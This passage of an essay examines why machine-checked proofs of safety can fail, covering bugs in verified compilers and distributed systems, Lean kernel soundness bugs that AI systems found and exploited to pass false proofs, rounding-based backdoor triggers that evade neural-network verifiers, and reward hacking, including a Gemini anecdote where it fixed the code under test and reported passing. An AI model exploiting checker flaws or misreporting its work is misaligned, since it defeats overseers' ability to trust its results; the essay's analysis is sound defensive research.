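The runtime therefore reserves 23 bytes and allows the program to write up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes of data after the first 24. Even the first byte of that data falls outside the memory the runtime requested. Attackers have long used faults of this kind, called buffer overflows, to take control of programs. This overflow affected every version of Lean 4 at the time, and a fix was awaiting approval when the programmer described it.

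The proof did not cover the overflow because a proof in Lean treats an array of bytes as a mathematical object, which takes up no memory. The runtime, written in C++ rather than Lean, has to allocate real memory for the array, and every Lean program that uses such arrays relies on the runtime to do this correctly.

Both attacks began with a file size that the archive reader did not check. If the agents had proved that the reader rejects any file size larger than the archive itself, it would have rejected both malicious archives. The overflow would still have put other Lean programs at risk.

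The Lean code ran more than 105 million times under fuzzing without a memory fault. That is a remarkable result, but the theorems explain only part of it. Lean's design prevents most such faults even in programs with no proofs, and Claude's own assessment credited Lean's type system. The fuzzers also checked mainly for crashes and memory misuse, so they might have missed a decompressor that silently returned the wrong file. The proof is much better evidence than the fuzzing that files come back unchanged.

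### Bugs in verified compilers and distributed systems

Yang and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in compilers 15 years earlier. They wrote Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, then compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the results. If one compiler's version gave a different result from the majority, that compiler was probably at fault. The hard part was to generate programs with only one correct result, because the C standard leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined and another 52 unspecified. If a program depends on any of these, two correct compilers may produce versions that give different results.

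Over three years, the researchers reported more than 325 bugs to 11 development teams. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. For example, one widely distributed version of the GCC compiler mistranslated a short function so that it reported 1 as greater than 255.

One of the 11 compilers was CompCert, which comes with a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves a program's meaning. Csmith found bugs there too:

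- Six were in the front end, the part that first reads the C program, which the proof did not yet cover. One made the compiler treat a true comparison as false.
- Two came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor. One of its instructions has room for a 16-bit number, which can be no lower than −32,768, but the description omitted this limit. CompCert produced an instruction containing −44,432. The next tool in the chain rejected it, so no faulty program resulted.
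- A handful of others made the compiler crash.

In terms of Sergey's formula, the PowerPC bugs were errors in X.

The researchers found no bugs in CompCert's middle end, the part that rearranges programs to make them faster, but they found middle-end bugs in all the other compilers they tested. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could not find a mistranslation, despite about six years of processor time spent searching. By then, CompCert's main developer had extended the proof to more of the front end, partly in response to the bug reports.

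CompCert's lead over other compilers later narrowed, at least on this test. One of the researchers ran a million new random programs through CompCert, GCC and Clang, and none of the three compilers mistranslated any. GCC and Clang, which are unverified, had needed hundreds of bug reports to get that far, and a million programs are a tiny sample of those people might write.

Distributed systems, in which several computers keep copies of the same data and must stay consistent even if some crash or messages go missing, are an even harder test for verification. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. They spent more than eight months reading and testing the code, and found 16 bugs. Their testing tools duplicated and reordered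 messages, interrupted disk writes and made the operating system return errors.

| Where the bug lay | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network, disk and memory | 11 | A crash at the wrong moment loses stored data |
| Specification | 2 | A server may carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | The tool reports success after the prover has crashed |
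| Protocol for keeping the copies consistent | 0 | |

Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang. In Verdi, the code could handle a user's request only if it arrived in one piece. Networks often split messages, and the server crashed when it tried to interpret the first piece alone. Verdi also periodically saved a snapshot of its data, but erased the old one before the new one was safely on disk. If the server crashed between the two steps, it lost the data.

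Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicated message could replace a new value with an older one, so a user could see the reply to a request without seeing the request. Chapar's developers answered, correctly, that the guarantee holds if the network behaves as the proof assumes, but UDP networks do not behave that way. The developers suggested several ways to fix the code.

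Another of Verdi's bugs occurred in code generated from a proven function. When a server has been offline, the leading server lists the entries the offline server missed, and each entry uses more of a part of memory called the stack. If the server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, the leader ran out of stack and crashed. The recovering server could then crash the other servers in the same way and bring down the whole system. The function computed the right list as long as it had enough memory, but Sergey lists unlimited memory among the assumptions behind Verdi's proof, and no real machine has that.

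The developers confirmed all the problems, though IronFleet's disputed whether one was a bug. IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once. The program did remove duplicate requests, but Fonseca and colleagues disabled that feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that their definition of correctness did not include this property, and that an application could remove duplicates itself. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. The developers' position was reasonable, but a programmer who misunderstood the guarantee could still have built an application that charged customers twice.

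### Why the bugs gather at the edges

Fonseca and colleagues also looked at a year of bug reports for four unverified distributed systems. Of the 555 bugs in their sample, 12 were in the protocols, and each system had at least one of these. They warn against comparing the totals with those for the verified systems, because the unverified systems do much more and have far more users. But protocols are notoriously hard to program, so it is impressive that a long search found no protocol bugs in the three verified systems.

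They explain that a proof adds a second check. A programmer's mistake survives in proven code only if a flaw in the specification or the verification tool hides it. Unproven code lacks this protection. The connecting code is especially exposed because it has to make the network and the disk behave as the proof assumes, and people may misunderstand either the assumption or the hardware.

Sixteen bugs in three prototypes are a small sample, and Fonseca and colleagues say they may have missed bugs in parts they examined less closely, such as the operating system. Still, the components where they found the bugs were typically only a few hundred lines of code, so engineers know where to concentrate their tests. The researchers' own tests for these components detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Extending the proof also seems to help, since IronFleet had the fewest unproven components of the three systems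 and the researchers found no bugs in its connecting code.

A small amount of unproven code can cause a large failure. Verdi lost data because a few steps ran in the wrong order, and lean-zip crashed because of one missing comparison. The number of proven lines was a poor guide to how safe either program was. If a system could cause a catastrophe, engineers need to know what even a short unproven part can do.

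### When compiled code enters the proof

The tools that check proofs are also programs, and they can have bugs. IronFleet's build tool ran a verifier on each file and checked its output for errors, but it stopped reading after the first message and missed a second one reporting that the prover had crashed. When the prover crashed, the build tool accepted any program, including one that asserted a plain falsehood. The developers had packaged the prover with incompatible files that did make it crash. They fixed these flaws, which were outside the part of the verifier that reasons about proofs.

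A more surprising failure involved Lean itself. Lean can evaluate an expression step by step from its logical definition, and its kernel can check the result. Because this is slow for long calculations, Lean also offers native_decide, which compiles the calculation, runs it on the processor and accepts the answer as an axiom. A proof that uses native_decide relies on the compiler. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in September 2026, describes a case in which the two methods disagreed.

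The function in question extracts part of a piece of text. Trail of Bits asked it for a single byte at an astronomically distant position, far beyond the end of the text:

- By the logical definition, the result is empty.
- When the compiled code runs, the result is the entire original text.
- Together these imply that an empty text equals a text that is not empty.

Any statement can be proved from a contradiction, so Trail of Bits was able to use this one to make Lean accept a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem short enough to fit in a screenshot. Anthropic's formalisation of the theorem takes 13 million lines. Trail of Bits found the flaw while using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to review code. Lean's developers merged a fix for a related memory problem about three hours after the report and removed the disagreement itself within five days.

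In lean-zip, the theorem was true but the code beneath it was faulty. Here the faulty code became part of the proof, so the theorem itself could be false. The kernel worked as intended throughout, accepting the compiled answer as an axiom. Lean's command for listing the axioms behind a theorem showed the extra one. People who receive proofs from an AI they do not trust, as Guaranteed Safe AI proposes, therefore have to read that list or reject such axioms automatically, even when Lean accepts the proof.

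### Neural networks and rounding

A neural network adds up long lists of numbers. Computers do this with floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, but verifiers usually reason about the sums as if they used real numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows how a certificate can be correct for the network computed with real numbers but wrong for the network that runs.

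The common 64-bit format can store 2⁵³ exactly, but the next number it can store is 2⁵³ + 2. With the usual rounding, adding 1 to 2⁵³ gives 2⁵³ again. The order of the additions therefore matters:

(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0, but (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1.

In a deployed network, the order of arithmetic operations depends on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the computer processes at once. When many processors share the work, the order can change from one run to the next.

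Many verifiers allow for their own rounding by keeping a lower and an upper bound for each quantity, and rounding the lower one down and the upper one up, so that the true real-number answer always lies between them. The deployed network's answer may still lie outside these bounds, because the computer running it may add the numbers in a different order. Suppose a network adds up 512 ones, then adds 2⁵³ and subtracts 2⁵³. Nothing needs rounding in that order, so a verifier concludes that the result is exactly 512. A computer that starts with 2⁵³ rounds away each 1 as it adds it, and ends with 0 after subtracting 2⁵³.

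Szász and colleagues turned this into an attack. They took a network that reads handwritten digits and inserted sums of this kind as hidden triggers. The network classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly when a sum came out as it would in the verifier's usual order, but only 0.11 per cent when it came out differently. One of these networks, running on a graphics processor with the PyTorch library, failed when it received images one at a time but worked when it received them in batches of ten. Another worked in 64-bit arithmetic but failed in 32-bit.

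They then gave the networks to eight verifiers, one of which they ran in three configurations. All of them caught the easiest trigger based on the order of addition. Half caught a trigger of medium difficulty, but Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck, because they had proved that the methods do not guarantee catching it. None caught the order-of-addition trigger with 512 ones or the trigger based on a change between 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic.

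These networks were built to deceive, and the trigger with 512 ones did not go off in any of the eight combinations of hardware, library and batch size that the researchers tried. In a network without a planted trigger, a change in rounding usually alters the outputs very little and matters mainly for inputs on the border between two answers. But a certificate is supposed to rule out exceptions there too, and Szász and colleagues cite earlier work in which reordering the additions was enough to produce misclassified inputs. A malicious developer could also use such a trigger to build a network that passes an inspection and misbehaves later.

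More precise arithmetic in the verifier would not solve the problem, because the verifier would still analyze the mathematical network rather than the deployed one. The bounds would cover the real outputs if the deployed network fixed the order and precision of every operation and the verifier followed them exactly. But the certificate would then apply to only one combination of hardware and software, so a new chip or a different batch size may require another certificate. If the order can vary, the verifier has to cover the worst case. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is computationally intractable in general, and they do not offer a verifier that can do it.

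### Matching the proof to a physical machine

Even if every layer of software is correct, someone still has to establish that a particular machine is running it. Tegmark and Omohundro propose checking proofs on inexpensive, extremely reliable hardware. This can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the machine is running the software the proof covers.

Dickson illustrates this problem with a DNA synthesiser that comes with a proof of safety. A buyer could check the proof, but the synthesiser she received might not match it, because a manufacturing defect or a secret back door could make its circuits differ from the design. To rule this out, she would need the full design and would have to take the machine apart down to its smallest components, and giving people that kind of access would create security risks. Chatbot users are in a worse position because they never see the computer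 that answers them. Dickson concludes that any such guarantee would need intensive and continuous physical inspection, which he doubts the leading AI companies would accept.

Ammann replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that cryptography can tie a proof to a particular system and show that nobody has changed the system since. In a typical scheme, a secure chip inside the machine holds a secret key. When the machine starts, the chip computes a short fingerprint of the software and signs it with the key. The buyer compares the signed fingerprint with the one in the proof certificate. If someone has altered even one byte of the program, the fingerprints will not match. This also works over the internet, so it would help chatbot users.

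Ammann accepts that people must also be able to trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware. An attacker who extracts the key from the chip can sign any fingerprint, whatever software the machine is running. Advocates therefore propose hardware that detects tampering and erases its keys. This makes Dickson's problem smaller, because inspectors can concentrate on the design and manufacture of one kind of chip instead of taking every machine apart. They still have to examine the chip, which requires its maker's cooperation.

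A signature of this kind also identifies only the software. The heater's chip could correctly confirm that it is running the verified thermostat program while the relay is welded shut. To find this fault, somebody has to switch the heater off and check whether the current stops.

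## When a capable system searches for what the proof left out

At Warsaw, the weather and the crew's decisions happened to produce a landing that the designers of the braking logic had not allowed for. The probability of an accidental failure like this depends on how often such landings occur. In a selected failure, a person or program searches through many possibilities and picks one that gets past the safeguard. Its probability depends on whether the search can find such a case, however rare it is in ordinary use.

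The overflow in Lean's runtime shows how much the two probabilities can differ. It occurs only for the 24 largest of the 2⁶⁴ file sizes a header can hold. Random sizes would trigger it about once in 8 × 10¹⁷ tries, but an attacker can trigger it by writing any of those 24 sizes in the header.

Suppose a verifier certifies designs, and one certified design in a million is harmful because of a gap in the proof. Anyone who takes a certified design at random runs a risk of one in a million. Now suppose an AI system generates N certified designs independently. The chance that at least one of them is harmful is

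1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)ᴺ,

which is about 1 per cent for 10,000 designs, 63 per cent for a million and 99.995 per cent for ten million.

A harmful candidate does damage only if the search returns it. If the search returns the candidate with the best score, and the score is unrelated to harm, the winner has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, as before. If a harmful design is a hundred times as likely to win as any given safe one, the risk rises to about one in 10,000. But if harmful designs always outscore safe ones, the search returns a harmful design whenever the candidates include one, and with a million candidates the risk is 63 per cent.

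Harmful designs may well score higher, because safety rules usually reduce performance and a design that gets round a rule avoids that loss. Suppose the heater has a fan, and the AI looks for the certified controller that warms the room fastest. An ordinary controller has to switch the element off as the sensor approaches 50 degrees. A controller that blows cool air over the sensor can leave the element on, so it warms the room faster and the AI selects it. The proof about the temperature at the sensor is still valid.

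A capable AI also has better methods than random sampling. It can read a checker's source code and work out where a check is missing, so it may need far fewer than a million attempts.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture, which is nearly a century old, states that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and multiplying it by 3 and adding 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

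On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof, written in Lean with the help of AI. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust to check Lean proofs independently.

The disproof was wrong. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explained the fault in a postmortem that skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Lean treats a proof as data whose type is the statement it proves, so checking a proof means checking types. Users can define new types from old ones, such as a family tree that consists of a name and a list of smaller family trees. When a definition refers to itself inside another type like this, the kernel replaces the inner part with a simpler type that it generates.

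Some types have a label that none of their data uses. When the kernel made its replacement, it dropped the label and never checked the label's contents. A user could put a badly formed expression there and get the kernel to accept a proof of False. In Lean, False is a statement that by definition has no proof, and every other statement follows from it, including the negation of the Collatz conjecture.

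Nanoda did check the label, but it had an unrelated bug. When an expression took a field out of a record, nanoda did not verify that the expression named the right type of record. Kumar's proof had an expression with this mistake in the place that Lean's kernel ignored, so neither checker caught it.

Three days after Kumar published his proof, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False. A proof of False conclusively shows that the checker is faulty, even to someone who knows nothing about the conjecture. De Moura's team produced a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report and released a corrected version the same day.

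According to the release note from Lean (2026), the bug also went undetected by comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from people or programs that might cheat. Comparator extracts the proof from the untrusted files in an isolated environment and compares what it proves with a statement supplied by the user. The list of axioms, which had exposed the false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, didn't reveal the problem either. According to Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Lean listed no axioms for the disproof.

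Experts found the fault in three days, but a claimed disproof of a famous conjecture was bound to attract their attention. A false proof that a controller is safe would probably interest fewer people, and an automatic gatekeeper would act on it immediately.

The case is evidence of what a search can find, but much weaker evidence that AI systems deceive their users. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* is a post in which two formal-methods specialists, Max and Thomas, make a bet about false proofs. In it, Max comments that Kumar found the bug and used it "cheekily" to launch his company. The company uses Candle, a proof checker with its own correctness proof, and Kumar is one of Candle's developers. Max adds that anyone who reviewed the disproof, including Claude, could find the cheat.

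### Was the double failure a coincidence?

Jeremy Chen reported the nanoda bug, and Bailey's project fixed it, a week before Gopinathan reported the Lean bug. nanoda therefore accepted the disproof only in a version that was a week out of date. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he cannot rule out that his AI model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to Lean, suggested instead that AI models had recently become strong enough to find such bugs, and that people were therefore finding them in both programs at about the same time.

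Nobody has published evidence showing which of the three explanations is right, and they have different consequences for anyone who relies on two checkers. If the timing was chance, such a pair of open bugs should be rare. If the model had read the report, then publishing a bug in one checker helps attackers against everyone who has not yet updated it. Breitner's explanation is the most troubling, because it means that even programs with nothing in common can become vulnerable at the same time when a better model searches them all.

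De Moura still concludes that a second kernel is worth running, since the attack needed two separate bugs. That is true, but one bug in each program was enough, and the two bugs could be different. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* defends cross-checking by arguing that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another. That is a good argument about accidental errors, but a system searching for flaws needs only one proof that gets past all the checkers.

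Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts one false proof in a thousand, independently of the other. Both will accept about one false proof in a million, so a search through a million false proofs has a 63 per cent chance of finding one that passes both. A third independent checker lowers that chance to about 0.1 per cent. Adding a checker takes modest effort and makes the search a thousand times as long. The calculation fails if the checkers share code or design. Lean4lean, another kernel for Lean, had the Collatz bug too, because its developers had copied that part of the design from the official kernel.

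### More false proofs, in Rocq and Lean

AI systems had begun to find kernel bugs before the Collatz case. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, guided by experts, found seven proofs of False in Rocq, another proof assistant, and none in Lean's official kernel. The result does not show that Lean's kernel was sounder, because the experts did not give the model equal guidance on the two systems, and Lean's developers spent much of that summer repairing their kernel.

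On 22 July, three days before Kumar published his disproof, Lean's developers fixed a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could exploit it only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel. According to Lean's release note, such a program already had more direct ways to make the system accept a bad proof, and comparator was not affected.

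The developers then reviewed the kernel more thoroughly. Lean's notes for its 10 August version list five definite soundness bugs, including Hulin's and the one behind the Collatz disproof. Two of the five could get past comparator unless the user also ran an outside checker such as nanoda.

Another set of repairs followed eleven days later, described in Lean's notes for version 4.33.1. One fixed a bug in how the kernel checked equality. To save time, the kernel stored which expressions it had found to be equal, and if it had matched A with B and B with C, it treated A and C as equal too. But its equality test was incomplete and could fail to match A with C when it compared them directly, so the result depended on the order of earlier comparisons. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found the bug with the company's internal models and reported it. An OpenAI agent then wrote two different proofs of False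 that exploited the bug, both of which Nanoda rejected.

Nanoda did not reject a false proof that exploited another of the bugs. The kernel had a test for whether an expression was a statement. When the test was inconclusive, it returned "no" instead of rejecting the expression, which let a proof skip a later check. OpenAI's models produced an exploit for this bug as well. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean does not have the bug.

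A third way to prove False exploited how Lean manages memory. Lean counts how many places use each piece of data. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could make this count overflow, causing Lean to discard data still in use. Nanoda was not vulnerable because it does not use Lean's runtime.

In about a month, nanoda had accepted false proofs twice, once in an outdated version, and rejected several others. This is a reason to run a second checker, but not to treat its agreement as close to certainty. These results also come from a period when people with strong new models were searching hard for bugs, and the developers fixed everything those people found. In a comment that Brossard quotes, de Moura wrote that "this is going to keep happening" because AIs are very good at exploiting soundness bugs in kernels.

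In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, published on Machine Logic, the proof assistant developer Paulson notes that people have found soundness bugs in many proof assistants, including Isabelle, and that for all he knows someone will find a very serious new one tomorrow.

### Proving something easier

An AI that has to produce a proof can also prove the wrong thing without tampering with the kernel. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* collects ways to do this. It argues that proof assistants developed among people who trusted one another, and have features that are harmless among colleagues but dangerous when used by a system trained to get results.

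For example, the proof assistant ACL2 has a command that makes it trust the user about a piece of code, after which the user can prove that 1 + 1 = 3. Someone could read a colleague's file very carefully if it contained the command, but the post's argument does not assume that colleagues are competent or trustworthy, because they are now AIs with a tendency to cheat. The post adds that users of Agda, another proof assistant, had filed 83 reports under the label for proofs of False, and 9 were still open.

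An AI may also replace a hard statement with an easier one. Suppose someone wants a proof that a translation from Python into Lean preserves a program's meaning. The AI could write a proof that assumes the program always finishes. Lean would accept it, but it may be useless for the programs that matter. In another case, a user gave an early version of Google's Gemini a sorting program with a deliberate mistake and asked it to write tests for the program. Gemini corrected the mistake while writing the tests, ran them on the corrected version and reported that they had passed.

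These are anecdotes, and the Gemini example involved tests, not proofs. They show that the problem exists, but not how common it is in current models. The mathematician Terence Tao gave a broader impression in Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, saying that if you give AIs a goal, "they will cheat like crazy to achieve the goal".

Training could make the problem worse. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for success, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to it. Lean is attractive for this because it can check millions of attempts without human help. But a proof that exploits a bug earns the same reward as a real one, and for a hard theorem it may be much easier to find, so training can become a search for bugs. Max writes that it is unclear whether people at OpenAI set out to find all the bugs they reported or some turned up when models cheated in training. He and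 Thomas also worry that a model trained to get past both a proof checker and the systems that monitor it could become good at deceiving people.

One reader of the post about adversarial robustness thought it too gloomy. He agreed that proof assistants were not yet secure against a hostile user, but thought they were much closer than any other system available to train an AI against. He blamed Lean's weaknesses on a lack of effort rather than any fundamental difficulty. He wrote his most important theorem statements with as little AI help as possible and searched AI-written code for suspicious commands, though he had not yet seen an AI attempt that kind of hack. He also said he knew of no holes in Lean's kernel, which was reasonable before the summer of 2026.

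Comparator deals with most substitutions, because the user fixes the statement in advance and the AI cannot change it. But Comparator cannot check whether the statement expresses what the user wanted, which is again the problem of validating a specification.

### The case for proof against a capable adversary

Omohundro shares the concern that a capable AI will search for flaws, but he draws the opposite conclusion. As in his paper with Tegmark, he expects powerful AI to exploit any flaw that a proof hasn't ruled out, so he thinks this search makes proof more necessary. He thinks any approach that works against powerful AI must use formal verification, though he doesn't claim that verification makes security easy.

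Evidence from ordinary software supports his view of unproven systems. Csmith found mistranslations in every unverified compiler it tested but no bugs in the proven middle of CompCert. An attacker can look for mistakes anywhere in an unproven program, but in a proven one has to look in the specification, the world model or the trusted base. These are smaller targets, and defenders know where they are. A proven system is still not necessarily safe from a capable adversary, who can attack the trusted base directly, as happened in the Collatz disproof.

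Defenders can shrink that target further. Breitner's lean-inductive-models translates Lean's complicated type definitions into simpler ones that a simpler kernel could check. Thomas describes such definitions as a weak point in Lean, and the Collatz bug was in the code that handles them. Developers can also add more checkers. Lean's Kernel Arena runs more than a dozen on awkward cases, such as *Test "nat-rec-k-lie"*. This file misdescribes a rule about whole numbers so that two ways of simplifying an expression give contradictory answers.

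By November 2026 mathematicians needed these tools for a much more demanding task. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He released 17 million lines of Lean and no conventional paper. Nobody could read it all, so confidence in the proof depended almost entirely on the checking.

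In December 2025, Rute (2025) complained in the Lean community's chat that Lean had no clear notion of correctness for adversarial situations, such as a proof from an AI. Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard posted four questions to ask of such a proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists them: whether the Lean version of the theorem means what mathematicians mean by it, whether the code compiles, whether the theorem it proves is the one announced, and whether the proof exploits a kernel bug.

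The Lean community answered all four within a day:

- Two separate comparison tools confirmed that the theorem was the version of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports this along with the results of Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who compiled all 175,187 modules and found that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms.
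- Nanoda and other independent checkers accepted the full proof. They worked from an exported file that contained no code to run, so no malicious program in the original could interfere.
- Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

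The proofs about con-leche and con-ron have trusted bases of their own, including whatever compiles and runs the two programs, but this checking is still far stronger than what the Collatz disproof passed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at once. After July, that can't be ruled out, but it is very unlikely with this many different checkers. Mathematicians had also long expected the hypothesis to be true, so a genuine proof of it is more plausible than a genuine disproof of Collatz was.

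Max has bet Thomas $256 that, within a year, someone will publish a false AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator and survives at least 48 hours of discussion by experienced Lean programmers before anyone finds the flaw. Both men expect more kernel bugs and expect AIs to exploit them. Max thinks some exploit will be subtle enough to get past the reviewers, and he mentions Rowhammer, an attack that exploits the physics of memory chips to corrupt their data.

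Thomas, who reviews this kind of code for a living, thinks that cheating leaves traces. The bad definition in the Collatz disproof had to go directly to the kernel because Lean rejects it as ordinary source code. Reviewers could automatically check whether Lean accepts every definition in a proof when it is written as source code. They can also load the exported file into a fresh copy of Lean and examine it in many other ways without running any of the attacker's code. A false proof would have to look normal under all of these tests. Thomas worries mainly that a small exploit is much harder to find in a hundred million lines than in a hundred.

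Proofs also have the advantage over tests and expert judgement that people can keep them. After a bug in the checker is fixed, people can use the new version to recheck every stored proof and find any that relied on the bug. Brossard recommends this to anyone who used Lean for critical work before the fix. In mathematics this almost completely solves the problem, because a false theorem does little harm in the days before someone withdraws it.

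Rechecking a proof later helps less if a gatekeeper lets an AI act as soon as its proof passes. It could show that a certificate for a power grid's controller was false, but the controller might already have caused a blackout. Limiting how many proofs an AI may submit would not help much either, because Lean's kernel is public and the AI could test its attempts on a private copy first. If an action cannot be undone, the operators could delay it while several independent checkers and human reviewers examine the proof.

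## How much confidence a proof of safety deserves

Operators deciding whether to act on a proof need to know how likely it is that the proof, or something it depends on, is wrong. The theorem doesn't include that probability, so they have to estimate it separately, as they would for any other evidence.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how this affects very small risk estimates. Let X be a catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument for safety is sound. Then

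P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

The first term is the risk if the argument is sound, multiplied by the probability that it is sound. The second is the risk if the argument is unsound, multiplied by the probability that it is unsound. A safety report or a proof supplies only P(X | A).

Suppose engineers prove that a chemical plant's controller has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster during its lifetime. There is a one-in-a-thousand chance that their argument is flawed, whether because of a missing hazard or a bug in the proof checker, and if it is flawed, the chance of a disaster is one in a hundred. The total is

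0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001,

or about one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the proven figure. A stronger theorem would hardly help. Even if the engineers proved that the risk was zero, the total would still be one in 100,000.

Engineers could do more by making the plant safer in case the proof is wrong. If a pressure valve and good operating procedures cut the risk to one in a million even if the proof is wrong, a one-in-a-thousand chance of that would add only one in a billion, and the total risk would be about two in a billion.

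### How often careful arguments are wrong

Ord and his co-authors looked at retractions, among other evidence, to get a rough idea of how often experts make serious mistakes. Most retractions follow honest errors. Journals in the medical database MEDLINE had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, but a statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious flaws is probably higher.

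To estimate how often risk analysts make arithmetic mistakes, Ord and colleagues looked at hospital drug charts, where the dose is wrong in about 1 to 2 per cent of cases even though lives depend on it. Risk analysts have more time to check their work, so the researchers considered one mistake per thousand simple calculations a reasonable guess.

These are distant analogies for a machine-checked proof, which should contain far fewer slips than a drug chart. But calculation is only one place where an argument can go wrong. Ord and colleagues separate it from the underlying theory and from the model that applies the theory to the case at hand. If T, M and C mean that the theory is adequate, the model is adequate and the calculations are correct, then

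P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C).

Suppose the theory behind a safety argument has a 0.01 per cent chance of being inadequate, the model a 1 per cent chance and the calculations a 0.1 per cent chance. The argument then has a 1.11 per cent chance of being flawed. A perfect proof checker would remove the calculation errors and reduce this to 1.01 per cent.

Model errors can be large even when excellent scientists know that lives are at stake. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. Their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, and the actual yield was 15 megatons. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew.

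Researchers examined three verified distributed systems and found bugs in all of them. For verified software, this is more direct evidence than retractions, and it suggests that the chance of some flaw is much higher than one in a thousand. However, few of those bugs could have caused a disaster in typical use, so a high P(not A) may come with a low P(X | not A). Anyone who uses the formula has to define which flaws count and use the same definition in both terms.

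### Colliders

Ord and colleagues tested their method on particle accelerators, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. One worry was strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. A 1999 analysis put the risk from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven below two in a billion per year. This estimate was based partly on cosmic rays, which have caused similar collisions throughout the universe without visible harm.

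That analysis took about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the analysis would have a 0.3 per cent chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the risk it reported.

The safety argument did contain a flaw. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. If such collisions usually destroyed planets, anyone left to consider the question would be on a planet that had survived. Their corrected argument put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the conclusion held up. The case shows that experts can miss a gap in an important safety argument, and that a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

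Ord and colleagues assessed the Large Hadron Collider at CERN by working backwards from an acceptable number of deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, a limit of 1,000 expected deaths allows a risk of disaster of about 1.5 in ten million. If the safety argument has a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 per cent. They thought few people would claim to know that probability, so they wanted more analysis before the experiment went ahead.

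A smaller published estimate would not have resolved this. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who had analysed the black-hole risk, spoke in a talk of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance of a mistake in the reasoning behind such a number is far larger than the number itself.

### Objections to the method

Ord and colleagues argue that when a risk estimate is already close to zero, almost any other value is higher. A flaw might mean the risk is lower than the estimate, as it did at Brookhaven. But an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, and too low by much more.

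The method still allows ordinary actions such as dropping a pencil. Nobody can be absolutely certain that this will not destroy the world, but there is no plausible way it could, and no reason to think that holding on to the pencil would be safer. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) applies similar reasoning to AI. In response to the related objection that a large enough imagined disaster would outweigh any tiny probability, it argues that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

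The method of Ord and colleagues also applies to doubts about the method itself. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and that people should take a report's estimate of one in a billion at face value. If the correct figure would otherwise be one in a million, the weighted average is about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's estimate.

None of these replies makes P(X | not A) easier to estimate. In the chemical plant example, lowering that guess from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand reduces the total risk from one in 100,000 to about one in ten million. The formula is a good reason not to quote the proven figure as the risk, but its own result is mostly a judgement about how dangerous the system would be without the proof.

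### Can anyone prove a fact about a machine?

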